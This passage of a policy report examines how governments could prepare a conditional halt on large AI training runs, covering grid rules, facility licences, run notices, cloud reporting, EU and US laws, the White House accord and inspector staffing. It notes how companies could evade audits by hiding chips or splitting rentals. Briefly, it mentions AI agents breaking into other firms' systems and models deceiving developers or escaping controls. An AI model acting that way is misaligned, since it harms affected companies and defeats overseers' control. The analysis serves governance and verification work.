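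Elsewhere in the United States, the power to cut off a site is split between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission. In June 2026 it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers, including the options for those that can reduce their demand on request. All six have filed proposals, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), but the proposals differ on when operators may curtail a site. FERC left siting and retail service to the states. Texas has its own grid, run by ERCOT and mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction. Latitude Media pointed out about an earlier Senate bill that rules for the interstate grid effectively exempt ERCOT, which has more large customers waiting to connect than any other American grid.

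The grid operator PJM, which serves 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, has already run into this division of powers. Its latest capacity auction, in which it buys commitments to supply power in later years, fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. In July 2026 it announced a package that included a registry of large customers and rules for curtailing them, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction*. FERC objected to the plan to curtail large customers that did not bring matching new generation, finding that it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). If a grid operator cannot easily single out data centres during a power shortage, a federal agency that tried to use the grid rules for an AI halt would face at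 least the same objection and would need a clear mandate from Congress.

Some electricity customers agree to interruptions in advance. FERC (2026) ordered PJM to offer new services to customers located beside a power plant. Some of these services are non-firm, meaning that the grid does not guarantee delivery. Customers who use them accept limits on what they draw from the grid under certain conditions, according to the National Law Review. This resembles consent to suspension, but the limit applies only to grid power, so the plant next door can still power the chips.

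Self-powered sites are the largest gap in any halt that depends on electricity. Bracewell's *Data Center Power Deals* (2026) lists "islanded" supply contracts, under which a data centre never connects to the grid, and says that many sites under development expect to run on natural gas. Grid rules can encourage data centres to bring their own generation. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, describes a FERC-approved process that shortens study and approval to 90 days for very large customers that bring new generation on site or nearby. A government could cut off an islanded site's energy only by shutting its generators or its gas pipeline. A facility licence avoids this problem because it applies to the chips, whatever powers them.

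### The energy act of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the Senate had passed 62–33 and the House 249–176. The act speeds up federal approval of energy projects and tries to keep the cost of supplying data centres out of other customers' bills. It requires new data centres to have plans to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or to build their own power supply, according to Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*.

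In the text released in September, the act's 20 MW threshold applied only to a rule that a data centre must pay the full extra cost of serving it, with none passed to other customers, according to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026). Sites under common ownership counted together. TechRadar's *Is it a perfect bill?* also gives 20 MW for the version that the Senate passed. The transmission pricing part had no size threshold in September, and Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners* reports none in the enacted law. A 20 MW site could hold about 20,000 H100-equivalents and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 116 days at half utilisation, so the threshold would suit a registry for a halt on the largest runs. But a site meets the act's main requirement by paying its bills, whatever it trains.

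Two provisions come closer to what a halt needs. Under the first, customers that accept interruptible transmission service will pay less for it, which may increase the number of sites that utilities can lawfully cut back. EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Law Requiring Bitcoin Miners and AI Sites to Bear Assigned* (2026) reports that the law deals separately with curtailment during foreseeable shortages and emergencies, while Coin Insider finds no conditions for interrupting the cheaper service. FERC must propose rules within 90 days, by early March 2027, and finish them within a year after that. The second provision, in the September text, let states require a data centre to accept limits on how much power it draws and when. According to Legal 500, the text's wording on less favourable terms for data centres, read literally, could also apply to existing sites.

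Other parts of the act make permission harder to withdraw. TechRadar reports that it restricts the cancellation of permits already issued, and the Associated Press reports that it limits who can sue and how far courts can block construction. Kircher and Cha (2026), in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability*, argued before the vote that it would give the executive new ways to grant data centres lasting exemptions from environmental rules. They oppose the act and emphasise its worst effects, but it probably does make it harder for a government to stop a site by revoking its environmental permits. The law covers AI training, the running of finished models and cryptocurrency mining alike, so it offers no basis for stopping only training.

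### Export licences for named sites

Export controls come closest to a facility licence because they attach conditions to the chips. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security opened its Validated End User programme to foreign data centres. An approved site could receive advanced American chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, its owner had to describe its customers and security and accept visits by American officials. The bureau could revoke the approval. The November 2026 rule on remote access also restricts which foreign customers a data centre may serve.

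Revoking an export permission stops future shipments but does not shut down chips already at the site. Those chips would stop running only if the original licence made their continued use conditional and the host government or operator complied. Export controls also do not cover American sites, where no export takes place, or sites that use Chinese chips.

Belfield proposes using export controls to enforce AI regulation in other countries. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. For a conditional halt, the agency could require each importing state to have a working power to suspend data centres. A state that refused to use this power after the trigger would lose access to new chips, though its existing clusters could keep training while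 the sanction took effect.

| Present instrument | Existing sites | Self-powered sites | Training without inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | cut-off equipment only at sites connected after 2025 | cannot stop them | cannot separate them |
| Interruptible grid service | can cut grid power to customers that chose it | cannot stop them | cannot separate them |
| December 2026 energy act | mostly sets prices, stops nothing | cannot stop them | cannot separate them |
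| US export licences | can block new chips and some foreign tenants | can block new chips | cannot separate them |

### Objections to licensing

Licensing makes a market more expensive to enter, and newcomers have fewer lawyers than Google to handle compliance. Belfield replies that a high compute threshold would exempt newcomers, since only a few very large companies can afford frontier training runs, and compliance would cost them a small fraction of what they spend. He wrote this in 2024 on the assumption that progress would keep depending on ever larger runs, and he says his proposals would be much less compelling if it did not.

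His reply holds for a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents today, but the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly. If the FLOP needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, then in three years a cluster of about 370 H100-equivalents could do what 10,000 do now. Many startups and universities could own a cluster that size, and MIRI's threshold of 16 would already cover them. Regulators could reduce the burden by asking small sites only to declare themselves, allow entry and consent to suspension. Only large sites would then need metering and drills.

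The largest companies may also capture the licensing office, shaping its rules to suit themselves and using it to keep rivals out. This could happen under Belfield's scheme, in which risk assessments would draw on industry best practice, which at the frontier is largely the practice of the companies being assessed. The risk is greatest where officials must judge whether a developer or a run is safe enough. A facility licence can instead rest on facts that anyone can check (the number of chips, the meters, the date of the last drill), and the law can oblige officials to grant it to every applicant that meets the conditions. If suspension follows automatically once the halt is activated, a captured office also has less room to spare its favourites, though its influence would then shift to the earlier decision on whether the trigger has been met.

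Existing sites are the hardest case because their owners invested under other rules and legislators usually protect them, as Texas did when it limited its cut-off equipment to new connections. A halt that exempted existing sites would miss the clusters on which developers train today's most advanced models. A government could instead give every existing site a provisional licence as soon as its owner declares it. The conditions on entry and consent to suspension would bind at once, while expensive ones, such as new meters or a move, would be phased in over several years. Owners would still object that they never agreed to suspension, and some would sue. If the licences take effect years before a halt is triggered, the courts can settle those cases first.

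## What developers and cloud providers must report before any halt

Officials would know each data centre's operator and tenants from the registry and the licences, but not which tenant is training a model. Training runs start and finish within weeks or months, much faster than sites change, and only the companies involved can keep officials up to date on them.

### What officials need on the day of activation

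An official drafting stop orders needs a list of the covered runs under way, with each run's developer, sites, planned size and compute used so far. The planned size shows whether the halt covers a run. The compute used so far shows how urgent the order is, because developers save copies of a model as it trains, and a copy from a run that is 90% complete may be nearly as capable as the finished model. The official also needs the name of someone who can stop each run within the hour.

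The developer could report most of this in one notice, filed before the run starts, that gives the planned number of FLOP, the number of chips, the start date and the sites' registry numbers. Officials could then estimate the run's progress without contacting the developer. For example, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents at half utilisation performs about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so a planned run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 days. If governments activated the halt on day 30, the run would be about 43% complete.

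Running totals correct this estimate when a developer adds chips, restarts after a failure or decides to train for longer. Monthly totals would be too infrequent for the example cluster, which performs 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a month. A better rule might require a report every 10^25 FLOP. That would mean a report every 2.3 days for the example cluster and every 23 days for one of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the developer's own software could send the figures.

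The law has to define what counts toward a model's compute total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) quotes the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who say regulators like compute as a measure because developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. But a developer can lower the figure by leaving out abandoned attempts, later adjustments to the model, or the work of another model that generated its training data. Officials can compare totals from several companies only if all of them count the same way.

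Incident reports serve a different purpose because an incident may itself trigger a halt. The developer will often be the first to see that a model has escaped its controls, and it will know that reporting this could halt its own training. Voluntary reporting would therefore fail when officials need it most. The law would have to require reports within a short deadline, and the whistleblower protections proposed for undeclared clusters could also cover concealed incidents.

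Each developer and site operator would give officials the name and phone number of a person with the authority to stop a training run, and of a deputy for nights and holidays. This would cost almost nothing. Officials could test the list by calling at random, since an unanswered call would delay a real halt by hours.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which keep their own records of how many chips each customer is using. These records give officials a second source, independent of the developer. Officials lack this source for companies such as Meta that train in their own data centres.

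A cloud provider can calculate the maximum possible size of a customer's training run from billing data alone. On H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes at least 10^11 chip-seconds, or 28 million H100-hours. A customer that has bought fewer hours cannot have finished a run that size with that provider. For early warning, the provider could report any customer that buys more than 2.8 million hours, a tenth of that amount, within 90 days. A customer training on 20,000 chips would pass that mark in six days but would need 116 days to finish a 10^26 FLOP run at half utilisation.

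The rule would also cover businesses that only run finished models, since about 1,300 chips in constant use for 90 days reach the same total. The provider would have to ask each reported customer what it is doing and file the answer with the hours. Bills cannot prove that the answer is true, but officials can use them to decide whom to question.

A developer could get around such a rule by renting 20,000 chips from each of five providers, either directly or through five subsidiaries. Each provider would see one mid-sized customer. Officials who received all five reports could add them up if the providers had checked who ultimately owns each customer. The export rule of November 2026 already requires some providers to check this to keep chips from companies based in China, and a domestic duty could use the same checks.

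The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require cloud companies to report the computing power of every customer. An earlier American plan was narrower. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. An American developer that rented American chips would not have appeared in those reports.

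### What the EU and the American states require

Of the main EU and US laws on advanced AI, only the EU's AI Act can require developers to disclose a large training run before it ends. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", its term for the dangers of the most capable models, if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that threshold or after it becomes known that the model will meet it, according to the Commission's *Article 52*. The act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, explains the rule by noting that developers plan large runs carefully and reserve the computing power in advance. The law firm Freshfields concludes that a notice may be due before training is complete.

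Which event starts the two weeks matters a great deal, because a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents passes 10^25 FLOP in 2.3 days. If its owner counted from that point, the cluster would perform another 6 × 10^25 FLOP before the notice was due. If the owner counted from the day it knew the planned size, the notice could arrive before the run began. The second reading fits the preamble better, and a government preparing for a halt should state it explicitly in law.

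The notice must include an estimate of the compute and the method behind it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Developers must also keep technical documentation, including the compute and training time, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. PPC Land reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life starts with the large pre-training run, the long first phase in which it learns from a huge body of data. None of these duties requires the developer to name the data centre, so the Commission could know that a run exists and how large it is, but not where to send an inspector.

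A model that its developer uses only internally may fall entirely outside the EU AI Act. The act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. A halt would need to catch these models early. A developer planning a European release could hardly claim the exemption for long, but one that trained a model to speed up its own research could argue that it owed no notice. The guidelines would not settle the dispute, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges.

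The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Documents go to the AI Office through EU SEND, a secure platform. But most of the important clusters are outside Europe. The Commission could not order a site in Texas to stop, and an American agency would need an agreement with the Commission to see its files.

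California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. About every three months, they must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries cover models that the public may never see and that the EU's notice may miss, but they describe only risks and don't include information about training runs or sites.

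SB 53's definition of an incident is narrow for a halt, because most of its categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that AI agents broke into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. A break-in that hurt nobody would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to get round controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A treaty that triggers a halt after a near miss would need a broader definition.

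New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The example cluster would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 72 hours and 6.5 × 10^25 in 15 days. The shorter deadline helps if an incident triggers the halt, but neither state's law gives officials a list of training runs.

### The White House accord

The US federal government imposes no comparable duty. Its draft rule on reporting large clusters never took effect, and it now relies on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment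 (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor also assesses them, and a board committee receives the reports. The signatories add that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Reports under the US AI accord go to each company's own board, so a government activating a halt would learn nothing from them. The accord's wording is also loose. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, notes that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. The word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord has no government-appointed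 auditor or common testing method.

The companies made more specific commitments on 3 December, when they met administration officials. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a White House statement that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes their commitment to announce a "roadmap and timeline" for technical controls by the same date. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given day, which is an improvement on September, but they still cannot check what the auditor finds.

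Current commitments have two gaps that matter for a halt. Two of the largest American cloud companies have made no promise, since Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the September meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the administration's arrangement for examining models, which the president ordered in June 2026, is voluntary and applies before public release. Training is usually over by then. The same law firm reports that a new federal "Super Intelligence Force" must deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October, or about 1 February 2027. That report would be a natural place to propose mandatory notices of training runs, though the administration has shown no sign of wanting them.

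| Who reports | What | When | To whom | Would it locate a run in progress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers under the EU AI Act, above 10^25 FLOP | compute estimate and method | within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing they will | European Commission | partly: developer and size, no site |
| The same developers | technical documentation | on request | AI Office | no, unless officials already suspect a run |
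| Large developers under California SB 53 | critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency | no |
| The same developers | summaries of risk from internal use | about every three months | Office of Emergency Services | no |
| Large developers under New York's RAISE Act | critical safety incidents | 72 hours, from January 2027 | a state office | no |
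| Signatories of the White House accord | findings on internal controls | no fixed schedule | their own boards | no |
| Developers, under the run notice described above | size, sites, chips, start date, contact | before the run starts, then running totals | halt authority | yes |

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

A run notice covers only the runs that a developer declares. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (November 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes a way to check the rest. He argues that leading AI companies should regularly report how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research and development, safety research, and inference for customers. Third-party auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support.

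Lifland wants this as a first step towards "pacing", by which he means any intervention that delays when AI systems reach a given level of capability. A government could pace unconditionally, for instance by capping the share of compute that goes to AI research at 10%, or only when a condition is met, such as a dangerous result in a risk assessment. A conditional halt is a strict version of the second approach.

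His main claim is that nearly every pacing scheme milder than switching off the chips depends on verifying how compute is allocated. A company that wants to evade a limit will either mislabel what its known chips are doing or do the forbidden work on chips that auditors cannot see. Auditors therefore have to check that the visible compute is doing what the company reports and that no other compute exists. This holds even for rules that never mention compute. If a government required developers to wait before using a new model internally, auditors would need to know that no internal chip was running it. A rule that demands only safety measures needs the same verification, because a company that fails to adopt them has to stop something, and auditors have to confirm that it has stopped.

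The claim is convincing for a halt that lets inference continue, because officials must be able to tell whether a company's chips are serving customers or training models to know whether it has obeyed. But Lifland sorts compute by purpose, and a halt restricts training whatever its purpose. A large training run for safety research would be listed as safety research in his scheme, even though it would breach the halt. Companies would therefore need to report the training in every category separately, along with the size of the largest single run.

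A government could, however, slow AI by limiting how many new chips factories make, and inspectors could verify that limit at the factories without knowing what any chip computes. A halt could also close some sites completely and allow inference only at others. Auditors would then need to examine only the open sites, though they would still have to look for hidden capacity. The part of Lifland's claim about a full inventory of chips is therefore more robust than the part about allocation.

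The more chips a company owns, the more precise its auditors' figures must be. If a company owns a million H100-equivalents, a 5% error could conceal 50,000 chips, enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 46 days at half utilisation. With a 1% error, the hidden run would take 231 days. A margin of error that is acceptable in an annual report may therefore be too large to show that a halt is holding.

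The proposal's weak point is that auditors may not be able to reach that precision. A United Nations (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI lists the amount and allocation of compute among what inspectors can verify today or in the near future. That is plausible when auditors work inside a cooperative company, with access to its job records and staff, and a national government can punish lies. It is much less plausible between the United States and China, which would need the on-chip meters that are still missing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats how much certainty a verifier needs as a separate question. A domestic regulator can accept rough figures that make cheating risky, but a rival state deciding whether to keep its own chips idle will want more certainty.

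Lifland also argues against limiting only training runs. If researchers keep improving their methods while large runs are on hold, the improvements build up into what he calls a "software overhang". Capabilities could then jump when governments lift the restriction, and meanwhile China or others could steal the unused methods. If training keeps becoming three times as efficient each year, the first run after a one-year halt could match one three times its size today. This estimate probably overstates the jump, because the halt would forbid the large runs in which researchers test many ideas. Even so, a government expecting a long halt has reason to collect figures on the compute used for research as well as training, in case it decides to limit both. Lifland describes his confidence as medium and expects he may be missing important considerations.

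### Keeping trade secrets

Companies will object that these reports would expose their plans. A rival that knew a developer had begun a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips could estimate when the next model would appear and how much it had cost. Allocation figures would show how heavily a company was investing in research. Cloud providers would have to hand over their customer lists, which many of their contracts forbid. A file with the location and timetable of every large run would also be valuable to foreign intelligence services.

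Much of the objection is about who sees the information, and officials can give each recipient only what it needs. Auditors would inspect job records on the company's premises and take away only totals. The halt authority would receive sites, sizes and contacts. The public might get rounded percentages some months late, or nothing, since Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but not essential. A law requiring cloud providers to report would also release them from their confidentiality clauses.

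Technical methods can reduce how much even the auditors see. *Verification for International AI Governance* discusses verifiable confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a sealed environment and issues a signed statement identifying the program, without revealing the data. The forum post *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design for states that do not trust each other's chips. In it, network taps record traffic and separate subsystems control what information can leave, with defences against both evasion and leaks. These designs are less mature than ordinary confidentiality rules, and a domestic regulator could start without them.

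Officials need most of the details only after a conditional halt is activated, which makes another safeguard possible. A developer could file each run notice in encrypted form and leave the key with an independent custodian, who would release it when governments declared the trigger met. Rivals and spies who broke into the regulator's files before then could not read the notices. However, officials would not discover an error in a sealed notice until they needed to use it. To catch some errors earlier, auditors could open a random sample every quarter. Contact names and site numbers should stay unsealed so that officials can keep testing them.

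## Inspectors: how many, with what skills and what right of entry

The registry, the facility licences and the run notices depend largely on what owners and developers declare, so inspectors have to visit the sites to check. Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors. Six include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to undeclared or suspect sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates data-centre inspections as deployable now, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Since the technology already exists, governments mostly have to prepare the inspectors and their right to enter sites.

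### The work inside a data centre

Inspectors would first count the chips and compare them with the registry. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start this immediately if governments let them in. A site with 10,000 H100s has 1,250 servers of eight chips each. If checking a server's label takes two minutes, a team of six would finish in about seven hours. The same team would need nine working days at a site with 100,000 chips.

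Checking a random sample of servers is much faster than checking all of them. Suppose an operator has removed or swapped 1% of the listed servers. The chance that 300 servers picked at random are all in order is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the team would find at least one missing or swapped server about 95% of the time, after less than two hours of checking. A sample drawn from the registry cannot reveal chips that the operator never listed, so inspectors would still have to walk through every room.

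The second job is to install and read cameras and meters. Data centres already have security cameras, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, foreign inspectors would probably want to install their own and point them at the chips to see whether anyone adds, removes or alters them. Inspectors and the operator would also watch the gates together. This is ordinary work for security and electronics technicians. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already runs more than 1,400 cameras and uses over 23,000 seals, according to a passage that Scher and colleagues quote.

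Checking records takes rarer skills. An inspector compares the run notices with the operator's job logs and power readings, and has to recognise when a job labelled as customer service looks like training. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors do this inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to code, logs and internal messages, and the right to question staff. The article argues that companies already record most of what inspectors need, and that states can steal trade secrets so easily that inspection would add little risk.

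The plan would catch a company that trained on its own known chips and kept honest logs. It is weaker against a company whose government is helping it cheat, because the forbidden run would use chips that appear in no log. The article relies on chipmakers' production and sales records to rule out such chips, but Epoch AI's count shows that these records still leave millions of chips untraced.

Interviews can reveal what the logs omit. Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers, with officials from the researcher's own country allowed to sit in. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Having two interviewers spend half a day with each one every year would take 5,000 working days, or about 25 full-time interviewers. The presence of a government official would probably make some researchers less frank, so they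 also need protected ways to report violations.

### How many inspectors

Staffing a post day and night takes 168 hours of work a week. At 40 hours per person, that requires at least 4.2 people, and leave, illness and training raise this to about five. If each site has two posts, one at the gate and one in the control room, it needs ten people, and 500 sites need 5,000.

The figure of 500 sites is only an illustration. If 500 sites held all 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI counted, they would average about 40,000 chips each. The table therefore also uses Pilz and Heim's range of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. That range is too high because it counts all data centres, not just those used for AI, but it dates from 2023 and misses newer sites.

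| Arrangement | People per site | 335 sites | 500 sites | 1,325 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two posts, day and night | 10 | 3,350 | 5,000 | 13,250 |
| One post, day and night | 5 | 1,675 | 2,500 | 6,625 |
| Two resident inspectors | 2 | 670 | 1,000 | 2,650 |
| Periodic visits, at the IAEA's rate | 0.27 | 90 | 135 | 360 |

The third row uses the staffing model of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, according to Scher and colleagues. These inspectors know the site well but do not cover nights.

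The last row divides the number of IAEA inspectors by the number of sites. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024, and heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* puts the number of inspectors at 350. Inspectors spent over 14,000 days at sites in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is about 11 days per site and 40 per inspector, so inspectors spend most of the year on travel, analysis, training and other work away from the sites.

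Periodic visits are enough until a halt is triggered, because officials only need to keep the registry accurate. During a halt, they would be far too infrequent for a site that is still running. At the IAEA's rate, each site would get a visit about every five months, but a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents can finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 23 days.

The number of inspectors depends mostly on how many sites stay open. If a halt closed 400 of the 500 sites and allowed inference at the other 100, staffing two posts at each open site would take 1,000 people. Sealing the closed sites and visiting them periodically would take about 110 more. Allowing inference at all 500 sites would take more than four times that total.

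These figures assume that one inspectorate covers everyone. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Treaties between two states relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while those among many states used an institution's inspectors about 47% of the time. An agreement limited to the United States and China would probably follow the first pattern, with American inspectors at Chinese sites and Chinese inspectors at American ones. If each government insisted on its own inspector at every post, including those at home, the 5,000 would become 10,000.

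Two governments have accepted more inspectors than the ten assumed here, though at a single factory. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked what left its gate, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount.

### What existing bodies could supply

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the ban on chemical weapons, has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The IAEA has 350, which brings the total to about 450, less than a tenth of the 5,000. Nearly all of them know chemistry or nuclear engineering rather than computing, and both bodies need them for their current work.

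The government bodies that deal with AI are also small, and they mostly examine models and documents. When the European Commission set up its AI Office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers and economists. The UK AI Security Institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models mainly under voluntary agreements with developers. Specialists from these bodies could help inspectors interpret logs, but there are too few of them to watch several hundred buildings.

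The inspectors' work would most closely resemble that of US export-control officers, who visit foreign buyers to confirm that controlled goods are where the buyers said they would be. Only about a dozen of these officers were posted abroad in 2024.

On the day of activation, a government needs only enough of the 5,000 people to verify the stop. The estimate of an eight-day activation lag assumed that inspectors reached every site at once and spent two days on travel and entry and three on counting. With teams of six, that would take 3,000 people for 500 sites. If each team went from site to site for 30 days, it could check six sites, so 84 teams, or about 500 people, would be enough. They could visit the 84 largest sites in the first five days, but the smallest would wait up to a month. Until then, the only evidence that training had stopped there would be the owner's word and any meters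 already installed.

### Recruiting and training before the trigger

The OPCW's history shows how long a new inspectorate takes to build. Governments opened the Chemical Weapons Convention for signature in January 1993, and a preparatory commission began work in The Hague a few weeks later. The treaty was to take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it, which Hungary did at the end of October 1996. The commission used that interval to bring in and train the first inspectors. The treaty entered into force on 29 April 1997, and inspections began that June. The planners therefore had four years to write procedures, and then 180 days' notice before inspections could be required.

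A conditional halt has no such notice period. If governments began hiring and training inspectors only when the halt was triggered, and took 180 days, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents at half utilisation could perform about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP before anyone checked it. Inspection rules can take even longer to agree. Belfield notes that the IAEA settled its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. He suggests starting with trial audits of the largest clusters, in which inspectors check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. Trials would also show how long a count takes, which is only an assumption in the estimates here.

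Pay is the main obstacle to hiring people who can read training logs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put an IAEA or OPCW inspector's pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on the most advanced AI. Only some inspectors would need to read logs, since technicians could do most of the counting, camera work and gate checks. If one inspector in ten needed that skill, a force of 5,000 would include 500 of them.

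Inspectors also have to stay long enough to become useful. The OPCW limits them to seven years, which means replacing at least a seventh of them annually. Under the same limit, a force of 5,000 would need more than 700 recruits every year, during a dormant period that might last a decade. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) describes the limit as a continuing problem for keeping the right mix of skills. It also reports a noticeable improvement after member states let the organisation rehire former inspectors in November 2024. An AI inspectorate could avoid the cap and keep departing staff on a reserve list. Reservists would need regular retraining, because AI changes much faster than chemical weapons do.

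Private auditors could also serve as reserve inspectors. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state designate private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. The state's AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct. Illinois's audit rule would create more work for auditors, and so will the external audits promised under the White House accord. These schemes would train people to examine safety practices and AI systems, so a government that wanted to use them in a halt would also have to train them to count chips and check power records. It would need to bar auditors from inspecting companies that pay them.

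AI companies have offered a smaller group of inspectors. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators inside AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators already working inside a developer would know its systems on the day a halt was triggered, unlike newly arrived inspectors. But the commitment covers only two companies, and either could withdraw it, perhaps just when a halt threatened its training. A government could make the arrangement permanent by writing it into developers' licences and requiring the evaluators to report to the halt authority as well.

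### The right to enter

A licence can require its holder to admit inspectors, but officials need a statute to enter unlicensed buildings, where hidden capacity would be. Chemical weapons law offers a model, because the treaty binds states while companies own most of the chemical plants. Under the 1998 US implementation act, officials need a warrant if an owner refuses entry. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 supports a national authority that handles declarations, inspections and licensing, and ministers report to Parliament every year on how the Act is working, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. A country preparing for a halt could create the equivalent for AI chips and arrange for a judge to be on call at all hours to issue warrants.

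A stronger version lets a facility operate only if it admits inspectors. American meat plants may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site, as Scher and colleagues point out. Under the same rule, a data centre would lose permission to run covered chips as soon as it turned inspectors away. Officials would not need to prove that any training had taken place, and the operator would have a reason to let inspectors in quickly.

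Foreign inspectors need a right of entry to the building, but they also have to get into the country, bring their equipment and communicate with their headquarters. The OPCW's note shows that these arrangements are still incomplete 28 years after the treaty took effect. Of its 193 member states, 49 had not arranged visas of the required two-year length, and 51 had not named an airport or other point of entry. Only 94 had provided flight-clearance numbers for unscheduled aircraft or explained how to get them quickly, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies. A missing visa could delay a team by more than the two days that the activation estimate allows for travel and entry.

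An AI treaty would have an easier start, because a few countries host most of the large clusters. Those countries could settle every formality before ratifying. The paperwork would still expire, so someone would have to check it each year and hold unannounced drills.

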